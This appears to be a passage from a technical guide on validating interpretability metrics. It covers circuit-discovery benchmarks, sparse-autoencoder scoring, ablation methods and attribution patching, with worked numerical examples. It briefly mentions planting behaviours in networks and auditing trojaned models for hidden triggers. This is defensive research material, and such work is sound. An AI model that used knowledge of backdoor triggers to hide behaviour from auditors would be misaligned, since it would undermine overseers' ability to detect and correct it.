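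The score depends on which input pairs are tested. In the example from Geiger and colleagues, a network that always answered "false" would pass 24 of the 32 tests (75%), so the original network's score of 81.25% is less impressive than it looks. Only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the answer, and the original network got 4 of those right. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the swap should change the answer keeps easy cases from hiding a failure.

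Swaps between inputs can also miss a constant contribution. Suppose that x3 is always 2 in the training data, and training produces

y = 1 - ReLU(1.2 - h1 - h2 - 0.1·h3).

This network gives the same outputs as the original on all those data. Swapping h3 between two inputs replaces 2 with 2, so unit 3 passes the check, but setting h3 to zero lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.55. The penalty in strict IIT permits such constants. A check should therefore include a second kind of intervention and also alter all the unintended components together, in case small effects add up or one component compensates for another.

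InterpBench shows how these checks can disagree. Gupta and colleagues intervened on each component and measured how often the output changed. For numerical outputs, they counted only changes of at least 0.05. With swaps, every component in the circuit changed the output essentially every time in 11 of the 16 main models. No component outside the circuit changed it more than 9% of the time, and in 12 models none had a measurable effect. But in one model, a component inside the circuit had an effect of zero. Setting components to their average activation also separated those inside the circuit from those outside it in every model except that one.

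Setting components to zero separated the groups less reliably. In 12 of the 16 models, every component in the circuit still had a larger effect than any component outside it, but in the other four the groups overlapped. In one of those four, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of the outputs when zeroed. In another, zeroing the circuit's components changed no outputs, while zeroing one outside it changed 10%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable intervention. Removing everything outside the circuit at once also lowered accuracy considerably on some tasks, especially numerical ones. On one numerical task, only 28.9% of the outputs stayed within 0.1 of the correct value, although 84.1% stayed within 0.25. Anyone using such a model should state which interventions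 support its stated circuit, and leave out components on which the interventions conflict.

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a network can check that it appears when it should, stays absent otherwise, and was absent before the extra training. They can't check which components produce it in the same way, because finding those components would require the kind of method that the network is supposed to test.

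### Do the results carry over to ordinary networks?

The main objection to all these networks is that what makes their mechanisms known may also make them unrepresentative. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm an ordinarily trained network has learned, but forcing a known algorithm on a network may leave traces that ordinary networks lack. Gupta and colleagues raise this objection against Tracr, arguing that researchers can't tune circuit-finding methods on such unrealistic weights. It also applies to InterpBench, whose models are tiny and perform one task each. Lindner and colleagues accept the point for their own compiler and recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

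Defenders reply that failure is still informative. SAEs rest on the assumption that features are directions, which is true by construction in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, and that the failure can't be due to features that aren't directions. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about circuits.

This reply works only if the test network is easier for the metric in every respect that matters, which isn't always true. A gradient-based metric could fail on InterpBench because the gradients there are unusually small, yet work well on an ordinary network. Lindner and colleagues likewise acknowledge that some methods may depend on properties that trained models have and compiled ones lack. A failure is therefore strong evidence against a metric only after researchers trace the failure to a property that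 ordinary networks share.

The evidence on whether results carry over is mixed. In SynthSAEBench, the SAE design that best recovers the true features is relatively poor at reconstructing activations, and it shows the same pattern on benchmarks with real language models. The pattern also held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the activity rates and the depth of the hierarchy. But in a separate study of benchmark scores, described in the first section, Chanin found that how well one score tracked true quality depended heavily on the details of the synthetic model. So a ranking of SAE designs may be more robust than a proxy score for their quality. For either, a result that holds across several plausible settings is much better evidence than a high score in one.

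### Choosing a network for a metric

The choice depends mainly on whether the answer key covers the same kind of component as the metric.

| Type of metric | Suitable test | What the answer key contains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of heads and MLPs, or membership of a circuit | InterpBench, after a first check on Tracr | Which components belong to the circuit | Small circuits and very small gradients |
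| Descriptions of what a component does | InterpBench with the AgenticInterpBench labels | The role of each component in the circuit | About two labelled components per circuit |
| Probes and searches for a variable's direction | Tracr with a rotated residual stream | The dimensions that hold each variable, layer by layer | No superposition unless compressed, and compression can change the mechanism |
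| Quality of SAE features | SynthSAEBench, with toy models for finding simple errors | Every feature's direction and activity | No network uses the features |
| Dimension of a representation | Points drawn from a shape of known dimension, with realistic noise | The dimension | Real activations may not form such a shape |
| Detection of a hidden behaviour | AuditBench or a trojaned model | The behaviour, and for a trojan its trigger | The responsible components are unknown |

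## Scoring whether a metric finds the known mechanism

A network with a known mechanism gives researchers a reference answer, such as a list of the components that carry out its computation. How they compare a metric with that answer depends on what the metric returns. A head-importance score ranks the components of one network, so researchers check whether the components in the reference answer rank highest. A benchmark score for SAEs gives one number to a whole set of features, and a single number can't be judged right or wrong by itself. Researchers instead collect many SAEs of varied and known quality and check whether the better ones score higher.

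### Precision, recall and AUROC

The most direct way to score a ranking is to select every component above some threshold and compute precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of selected components that are in the key, and recall (R) is the share of the key's components that are selected. A common summary is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

In the three-unit network, the key contains units 1 and 2. On the input (0.3, 0.4, 1), gradient times activation gives G = (0.3, 0.4, 0). A threshold of 0.35 selects only unit 2, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 selects both units and raises recall to 1. The ranking is perfect in both cases, so the lower recall comes from setting the threshold too high.

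AUROC needs no threshold. It compares each component in the key with each component outside it, and equals the share of these pairs in which the component in the key scores higher, counting ties as half. The three-unit network has two such pairs, unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 3.

| Score | Values at (0.3, 0.4, 1) | AUROC | Values at (1.5, 0.2, 1) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score G | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
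| Ablation score A | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 1 | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| Activation h | (0.3, 0.4, 1) | 0 | (1.5, 0.2, 1) | 0.5 |

G gives three zeros on the second input because the output has levelled off at 1. Both pairs tie, so AUROC falls to 0.5, the chance level, although the network is the same. A misses only unit 2, since unit 1 alone is enough to keep the output at 1. The activation score also gets 0.5 on this input, but it has no ties because it ranks unit 1 first, unit 3 second and unit 2 last. Counting ties shows whether an AUROC of 0.5 comes from a score with no information or from one with as many errors as successes.

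Recovery therefore depends on the test inputs and on whether the averaging comes before or after computing the AUROC. The average of G over these two inputs is (0.15, 0.2, 0), which has an AUROC of 1, while the average of the two AUROCs is 0.75.

AUROC can also be high when the metric is of little practical use. Suppose that 10 of a network's 1,010 connections belong to the mechanism, and that the metric ranks 10 connections from outside the mechanism first, followed by the 10 in it. Each connection in the mechanism scores higher than 990 of the 1,000 outside it, so AUROC is 0.99, but a researcher who inspects only the ten highest-scoring connections finds none of the mechanism. When the mechanism is a small part of the network, precision among the top few components is worth reporting alongside AUROC.

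### Circuit-discovery methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to compare five circuit-discovery methods on the 16 main InterpBench models, scoring connections rather than whole components. Some of these methods return a circuit instead of a ranking, but each has a setting that makes the circuit larger or smaller. Each value of that setting gives a recall and a false positive rate (the share of connections outside the key that are included in the circuit), and AUROC is the area under the curve through those points.

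| Method | How it chooses what to keep | AUROC compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Tests connections by intervention, working back from the output | |
| Subnetwork probing (SP) | Learns by gradient descent which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many | Lower, p ≈ 0.0004 |
| Edgewise SP | Does the same for connections | Lower, p < 0.05 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients | Lower, p < 0.05 |
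| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages the gradients at 10 points between two activations | No significant difference |

The effect size for ACDC against SP was 0.742, so a randomly drawn ACDC result beats a randomly drawn SP result about 74% of the time. Across the comparisons, effect sizes ranged from 0.54, which is almost no difference, to 0.91. Earlier comparisons relied mainly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and they found SP about as good as ACDC.

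Integrated gradients can help, as in the three-unit network. For the input (1.5, 0.2, 1), it averages the gradients at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the activations. The sum h1 + h2 is 0.85 at 50% and 1.02 at 60%, so the gradient for units 1 and 2 is 1 at the first five points and 0 at the other five. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the activations gives (0.75, 0.1, 0), with an AUROC of 1. Plain G, which uses only the gradient at 100%, had an AUROC of 0.5.

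Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in their models could explain the poor results of SP and EAP. If so, the comparison partly measures a peculiarity of the benchmark. Sixteen models are also too few to establish that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, which Gupta and colleagues conclude from the lack of a significant difference between the two. EAP with integrated gradients was not significantly different from edgewise SP either, and ACDC did beat edgewise SP. On one model, every other method except EAP did better than ACDC. The methods also used different measures of output error, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the error measure.

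### Matching learned features to true ones

An SAE's features aren't labeled with the true features they correspond to, so the researcher first has to match them. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the researcher pairs learned and true features one to one to make the total similarity as large as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. For SAEs, the similarity can be the absolute cosine between the two features' directions.

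Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The best one-to-one pairing has cosines of 1 and 0.6, so MCC is 0.8. If each learned feature were instead matched to its nearest true feature, both would be matched to (1, 0) and the average would be 0.9, even though neither learned feature is close to (0, 1). One-to-one matching prevents two learned features that resemble the same true feature from both being scored against it.

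MCC compares feature directions but doesn't measure when the features are active. Chanin therefore uses a second measure of true quality. It matches each learned feature to the true feature it correlates with best, then computes F1 for whether the two are active on the same samples. The two measures can rank SAEs differently. As an SAE activates more features at once, MCC tends to rise or level off, but F1 falls because the features become active when they shouldn't.

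MCC and F1 can both equal 1 even when an SAE's reconstructions are badly wrong. This can happen if the SAE learns every direction and every pattern of activity correctly but pairs them wrongly, for example by writing the "dog" direction whenever the text is about boats. The wrong pairing doesn't lower either score, because MCC matches only the directions and F1 matches only the activity. Checking the reconstruction error as well reveals the problem.

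### Auditing scores for whole SAEs

With true quality defined, one can test a score that grades a whole SAE. Chanin tested scores from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks, using the synthetic activations of SynthSAEBench. The test set had 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had room for 4,096 of the 16,384 true features. Chanin added three degraded copies of one SAE, two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder (the part that holds the feature directions). Chanin also added an oracle built from the first 4,096 true features with their exact activations.

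Three benchmark scores could run on this synthetic data:

- Sparse probing selects the k features that best indicate a concept, trains a small classifier on them and measures its accuracy.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of four related concepts. It then zeroes the N features that matter most to one classifier and subtracts the average damage to the other three from the damage to that one.
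- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then zeroes the N features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

The negative controls used true features that the SAEs were presumably too small to learn, so performance on them should not reflect an SAE's quality. The table gives rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs.

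| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 16, combinations of learned and unlearned features | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16, single unlearned features (negative control) | 0.19 | -0.37 |
| TPP, N = 10 | -0.03 | -0.69 |
| TPP, N = 10, unlearned features (negative control) | 0.42 | -0.03 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | -0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
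| SCR, N = 500 | -0.64 | -0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality reasonably well. TPP at its standard setting of N = 10 is unrelated to MCC, and its correlation with MCC is higher on the negative control than on the features it should measure. SCR at N = 10 scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs higher than the oracle, an SAE that is correct by construction, though it looks acceptable without that comparison. Including an oracle exposes this kind of fault because a metric can rank ordinary SAEs fairly well and still give its highest scores to SAEs that are not correct.

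With k = 16 and single learned features, sparse probing can hardly separate good SAEs from better ones. Almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The negative control is also less reliable than the table suggests. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their sizes varied, the correlation on single unlearned features rose as high as 0.73, because related learned features gave the classifier indirect access to the unlearned ones.

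The result also depends on which SAEs are included. Including the degraded copies and the oracle raised TPP's correlation with MCC from -0.03 to 0.18. A few very bad or very good examples can make a score look valid even when it can't rank the SAEs that researchers would compare, so it is worth reporting the correlation among ordinarily trained SAEs separately.

Degraded copies are more useful as a separate test. Chanin also made two degraded copies of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. The next table includes three additional scores: sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5; a description score like the one Heap and colleagues tested on random networks; and RAVEL, which measures whether editing features changes one fact about an entity without changing others.

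| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | -0.002 | -0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the SAE's output, but the first three scores barely change because they only use the feature activations. TPP and SCR fall to about zero, so they pass a test that sparse probing fails. These results show that a metric can detect a broken SAE without being able to rank working ones, and vice versa.

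Scoring SAEs throughout training provides another check that doesn't require ground truth. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored them at 28 points during training. TPP with N of 50 or more declined over training in all four SAEs, and SCR declined in two of them even at N = 10. Taken at face value, these declines imply that less training makes a better SAE. For a harder comparison, Chanin trained four close variants of one design from three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants clearly better than chance, and four of those simply measured reconstruction. SCR at N = 10 scored a different variant highest for each of the three seeds.

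Random choices within the benchmarks add noise too. Over five reruns on the same SAE, the standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean for sae-probes, 0.5% for the description score and 4.4% for SCR at N = 10. For TPP at N = 10 it was 39%, so a single run of TPP is very weak evidence of which of two SAEs is better.

Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR and regards sae-probes as the most reliable of the scores tested. The evidence against TPP and SCR is strong because it comes from several independent tests, including some on a real language model. The evidence for the other scores is weaker. The description score and RAVEL require real text or a real language model, so synthetic data cannot test them, and the correlations for sparse probing come from one family of synthetic data.

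### Good reconstruction without the true features

Many SAE papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus the SAE's squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether an SAE that rebuilds activations well from a few features at a time has found the right features. It uses synthetic data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. The SAEs also had room for exactly 3,200 features and used 20 at a time, which should have made the true features easier to find.

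In the easier setting, all features were equally common. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction BatchTopK learned. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. In the harder setting, some features were much more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

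TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so a lack of information does not explain why the other designs failed. The study attributes the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each sample. BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch, which allows more alternative ways to reconstruct the data. In the harder setting, TopK recovered far more of the true features than the other designs, but explained variance did not reflect this difference.

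For real language models there is no list of true features, so the study compares trained SAEs with SAEs that could learn very little. In one baseline the feature directions are random and fixed. In another, they may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The last baseline fixes random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

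| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with 1 feature | Probing with 5 features | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random fixed directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with directions near random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

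No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score, so "match" is too strong for these numbers. The baseline that equals the trained SAE at causal editing scores 0.126 lower when probing with five features. In the study's significance tests, the trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality.

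The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still learn a good deal. It can reach a cosine of √(1 - 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. The study partly addresses this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine to about 0.31. The score for causal editing then fell only to 0.681, and the score for probing with one feature only to 0.637. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of how much an SAE has learned, since one that has learned much less can score nearly as high. The study presents its result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs, and recommends reporting the baselines with every new design.

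### Recovery scores also need testing

Validating a metric with MCC assumes that MCC is itself valid. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) puts such scores through the same kind of test, using representations built by hand from known factors. The representations were not trained, so every error came from the score. The paper's MCC uses the correlation between a learned value and a true factor across samples, instead of the cosine between two directions.

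Their negative control is an encoder that outputs random numbers unrelated to the factors, so it should score about 0. But its MCC was 0.83 when it had as many dimensions as factors and half as many dimensions as samples.

The reason is that matching picks the best of many chance correlations. Over n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is roughly

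√(2·ln m / n),

which grows with the number of dimensions m and shrinks with the number of samples. Joshi and colleagues give a rule of thumb that MCC is unreliable once m/n reaches about 0.1. A language model layer with 4,096 dimensions would need more than 40,000 samples to stay below that, and researchers often use a few hundred.

The rule doesn't quite follow from the formula. The formula gives 0.28 for 50 dimensions and 100 samples, but 0.04 for 5,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples, even though the ratio is the same. It also can't reproduce the measured 0.83, because it never exceeds 0.61 at that ratio. It is safer to run a random encoder with the same m and n as the real experiment and report both scores.

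Direction-based MCC also has a chance level, which depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of samples. In SynthSAEBench, a random direction's closest match among the 16,384 true features has a cosine of about 0.15, so the values of 0.56 to 0.79 in Chanin's audit are far above chance. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, as in the random-baseline study, the closest match has a cosine of about a third. An average cosine of 0.4 would be only slightly above chance there, so counting only matches above 0.8, as that study does, is sensible.

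More samples won't cure the other faults. The first arises when the true factors are correlated. Suppose that an encoder mixes two factors of equal variance, returning 2·z1 + z2 and z1 + 2·z2. If the factors have a correlation of ρ, each output correlates with its matched factor at

(2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ).

MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, even though the encoder mixes them equally in both cases. The higher score makes it look as if the encoder separates the factors almost perfectly. This matters for language models because real concepts often occur together.

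MCC also ignores missing factors. If an encoder returns one of ten factors perfectly and drops the other nine, MCC is 1, because it averages only over the matched pairs. Chanin's oracle also has an MCC of 1, although it lacks three quarters of the true features. MCC is still reasonable for comparing SAEs of equal size, but supporting a claim to have found *the* features of a model also requires measuring the share of true features recovered.

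Finally, MCC can be too low. If an encoder represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the angle is fully recoverable from the two together, but neither alone correlates perfectly with it. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as they spread each factor over more outputs.

An alternative to MCC is R², the share of a factor's variance that a linear probe can predict from all the outputs together on held-out data. R² stayed near 0 for the random encoder, and correlated factors did not inflate it. When only one of ten independent factors is present, it is correctly about 0.1. But R² is 1 for any invertible linear mixture of the factors, so a high R² isn't evidence that each factor has its own feature. MCC is therefore suited to the claim that individual features correspond to individual factors, and R² to the weaker claim that the representation contains the factors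 in linear form.

### When several answers are right

All of these scores treat the answer key as the only correct answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) tested that assumption on small networks that compute logical functions, where every candidate explanation could be listed. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour of one network, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the network's activations. A metric that returns a valid explanation missing from the key would lose marks.

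Some alternative circuits match the network only because the test inputs are too narrow. In the three-unit network, suppose x1 and x2 are always at least 1. The output is then always 1, and either unit 1 or unit 2 alone reproduces it. A circuit with only unit 1 has a recall of 0.5 against the key, even though it matches the full network on every test input. Adding the input (0.3, 0.4, 1) shows that unit 1 is not enough, because the full network returns 0.7 and unit 1 alone returns 0.3.

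Other alternatives produce the same output for every input but compute it differently. A network that reports whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1 could compute "at least one" and "both", then check for the first without the second. It could also compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then check for either. Suppose its builders planted the first algorithm, so the hidden layer holds only "at least one" and "both". These have the same values for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer can't represent "a but not b", which is true for only one of those inputs. A metric that returned the second algorithm would therefore misidentify the mechanism, even though that algorithm gives the correct outputs.

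An alternative can also be as good as the key. Suppose two components, A and B, hold the same positive value, and the network uses the larger of the two together with a third component, C. Keeping either A and C or B and C reproduces the output on every input. If the key lists only A and C, a metric that returns B and C gets a precision and a recall of 0.5.

The key can also be more detailed than necessary. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so an encoder that returns only temperature and current has lost no information. When a redundant quantity depended on two others, none of the scores they tested reliably showed that no information was lost, because the probes failed to learn the relation.

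A fair way to score equivalent mechanisms has four steps:

1. Before running the metric, list every answer that the written claim counts as correct. This includes reordered or rescaled copies and interchangeable components.
2. Score the metric's answer against each entry in the list and keep the best result. For a selected set S and a list of accepted sets K, this is the maximum of F1(S, K) over K.
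3. If the answer isn't on the list, give it the intervention tests that the planted mechanism had to pass, for the components inside the proposed mechanism and for those outside it. If it passes, add it to the list and rescore every metric, including those that have already run.
4. Report the score against the original key as well as the score against the full list.

The second step makes it easier for a metric to succeed by luck. With four components, a random choice of two is right one time in six if only one pair is accepted, and one time in three if two pairs are. Random answers should therefore be scored by the same rule, and the metric should beat them by a clear margin.

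The third step keeps wrong answers off the list. In the two-bit example, "a but not b" would fail because no swap of hidden activations could change that variable as the algorithm requires. The answer "B and C" would need an equally careful test. Zeroing A leaves the output intact, but swapping in a larger value for A changes it, so B and C are sufficient for the behaviour even though A can also affect it. Whether "B and C" is acceptable depends on whether the metric claims to find a sufficient set of components or all the components that take part.

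If two explanations pass every test the claim requires, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the planted one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict and control a network. Either explanation may be enough for someone who wants to edit a behaviour, but showing that a network does not use a certain kind of information requires ruling out the alternatives, because one of them might involve that information.

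## Comparing predicted with actual output change

Most networks have no known mechanism to check a metric against, but researchers can still test the metric's predictions. They use a component's score to predict how altering the component will change the output, then alter it and compare the predicted change with the actual one.

### The procedure

1. Fix the output measure M, such as the log-probability of the correct word or the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.
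2. Draw the components to test at random, without looking at their scores.
3. Choose the intervention, including the exact value that will replace each activation.
4. Turn each score into a prediction and write it down.
5. Alter one component at a time, rerun the rest of the network, and record the change in M.
6. Compare the predicted changes with the actual ones.

Gradient-based predictions fail with some output measures. KL divergence, for example, measures how far the altered network's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum for the unaltered network, and its gradient there is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that a gradient-based score then predicts no effect for any component. They instead used task-specific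 measures, such as a logit difference, which can rise as well as fall.

The random draw matters because testing only the highest-scoring components can show that some of them have no effect, but can't uncover important components with low scores. Gradient-based methods often give important components low scores. In a small network, testing every component is better than sampling. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs per input.

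The form of the prediction depends on the written claim. G, the activation times the gradient, predicts the size and sign of a change. The head score of Michel and colleagues takes an absolute value, so it predicts only the size. A claim that heads with higher scores cause larger changes predicts only the order of the changes, so testing it on size or sign would be unfair.

The test must also be able to fail. The ablation score A already measures the effect of zeroing a unit, so comparing it with that effect on the same input compares a number with itself. The score has to predict something else, such as the effect of zeroing the unit on new inputs or the effect of setting it to a value other than zero.

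### What to put in the component's place

Ablating an activation always means replacing it with another value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines several replacements, and each suits a different question.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which shows what the network does without the component's contribution.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference dataset, usually computed separately for each token position. This keeps whatever the component contributes on every input and removes only the variation.
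- Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input drawn at random. It also removes the information about the current input, but the replacement is a value that the component really takes.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the value on a matched input that differs in one respect, such as a swapped name. This is activation patching, and it tests whether the component carries the information that differs.
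- Optimal ablation uses the constant that leaves the network's loss as low as possible. The remaining damage shows how much the network needs the component to vary at all.

A researcher can also move the activation only part of the way to its replacement. A small step tests whether the gradient gives the correct local rate of change, and larger steps show how far the activation can move before that rate stops predicting the output change accurately.

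In the three-unit network, the input (1.5, 0.2, 1) gives an output of 1. Suppose x1 is 0 on half of the inputs in the reference data and 1 on the other half. Unit 1 then has the following effects.

| Replacement for h1 | New value of h1 | New output | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reference average | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Value on a random reference input | 0 or 1 | 0.2 or 1 | 0.8 or 0, on average 0.4 |
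| 90% of its own value | 1.35 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. Mean ablation and resampling use the same reference data but give different results because the output levels off at 1, so the effect of substituting the average value differs from the average effect of substituting individual values.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it has no special meaning for most components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state. If a component always contributes about 5, the later layers have adapted to that value, and zeroing it removes a constant they rely on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation harsher than mean ablation for this reason. A subnetwork had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were zeroed than when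 they were replaced with their averages.

The choice between zeroing a component and replacing it with its average matters less when that average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the units most responsive to grammar from seven language models, once by zeroing them and once by replacing them with their averages, and correlated the two sets of drops in accuracy. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, the average activations were around 0.0001 or less, so the two interventions were nearly the same. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero.

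Other comparisons found close agreement. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for school mathematics lowered the score on that task by 40.6 points when they were replaced with zeros and 36.3 when they were replaced with averages, compared with about 6 for five random heads. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested them on recalling facts. The first-layer MLP ranked first whether the replacement was zero, the average or the value from another prompt. Both results concern the most important components, whose effects are large enough to remain clear when the method changes. Agreement is harder to get further down a ranking. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that do well when activations are swapped between inputs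 do much less well when activations are set to zero.

### The direction of a patch

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean input, which produces the behaviour, and on a corrupted input, which doesn't. The researcher can then copy an activation from either run into the other. *how to think about activation patching* describes copying from the clean run into the corrupted one as a search for activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way shows whether the behaviour breaks without the clean activation.

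One of these effects can equal the full output difference between the runs while the other is zero. In the three-unit network, let the clean input be (1, 1, 0), with an output of 1, and the corrupted input be (0, 0, 0), with an output of 0. Copying the clean h1 into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so unit 1 is sufficient. Copying the corrupted h1 into the clean run changes nothing, because unit 2 keeps the output at 1. Researchers therefore have to specify which run they will alter when they make a prediction. The gradient predicts both results correctly if it is computed in the run being altered, because it is 1 in the corrupted run and 0 in the clean run.

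A score can also fail the test because it measures only direct effects on the output. *reward-lens* (2026) studied reward models, which grade the answers of other language models with a single number. Its attribution score measures how much each attention block or MLP adds directly to the final grade. Patching also captures a block's indirect effect, which comes from changing the input of later blocks. In six comparisons over the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the sizes of the attribution scores and the patching effects never exceeded 0.3, and the only two significant correlations were negative. In one comparison, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution and almost no patching effect, while the first MLP had the largest patching effect. The attribution score may well be accurate about direct contributions, but it doesn't support a claim about what the grade depends on.

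### Measures of agreement

Here, Δ_i is the actual change in M when a researcher alters component i, and p_i is the predicted change. Five measures of agreement between them are useful.

- The slope of the straight line that best fits the actual changes as a function of the predicted ones. A slope of 1 is ideal if the line also passes through zero.
- R², the share of the variance in the actual changes that this line accounts for. It equals the square of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.
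- The rank correlation, which compares only the order.
- Sign agreement, the share of components for which p_i and Δ_i have the same sign.
- The error on the largest effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, average |p_i - Δ_i| over the five components with the largest actual effects and divide by the range of actual effects. They call this the top-5 relative error.

The fitted line in R² can hide errors of scale, because the fit stretches the predictions before comparing them. A stricter version omits the fit,

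1 - Σ(Δ_i - p_i)² / Σ(Δ_i - average Δ)²,

and becomes negative if the predictions do worse than always guessing the average.

Suppose five components have actual effects of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, -0.1). Metric P predicts (0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16), and metric Q predicts (0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, -0.1).

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.9 |
| R² with a fitted line | 0.94 | 0.95 |
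| R² without fitting | -0.02 | 0.94 |
| Slope | 21 | 1.09 |
| Sign agreement | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Error on the two largest effects, as a share of the range | 45% | 6% |

P ranks the components better than Q, so a rank correlation alone would have favoured it. P also has an excellent R², but it predicts nearly the same effect for every component and gets one sign wrong. It is good enough for choosing which component to inspect first, but finding out whether a component matters at all requires Q.

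### The gradient estimate and its error

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a model with thousands of heads or millions of features. Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching: Activation Patching At Industrial Scale* introduced attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch between two inputs using two forward passes and one backward pass. The method assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation.

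Let a be a component's activation and a + δ its replacement, and treat M as a function of this activation alone, with everything after it recomputed. The actual effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) - M(a).

Now imagine moving the activation gradually, so that it equals a + tδ as t goes from 0 to 1. The rate at which M changes along the way is the gradient at the current point times δ, and adding up these rates gives the whole effect,

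Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt.

Attribution patching evaluates the rate only at the start and assumes that it stays the same. The estimate is

p = ∇M(a)·δ.

For zero ablation δ is -a, so p is -G, the predicted drop with its sign reversed.

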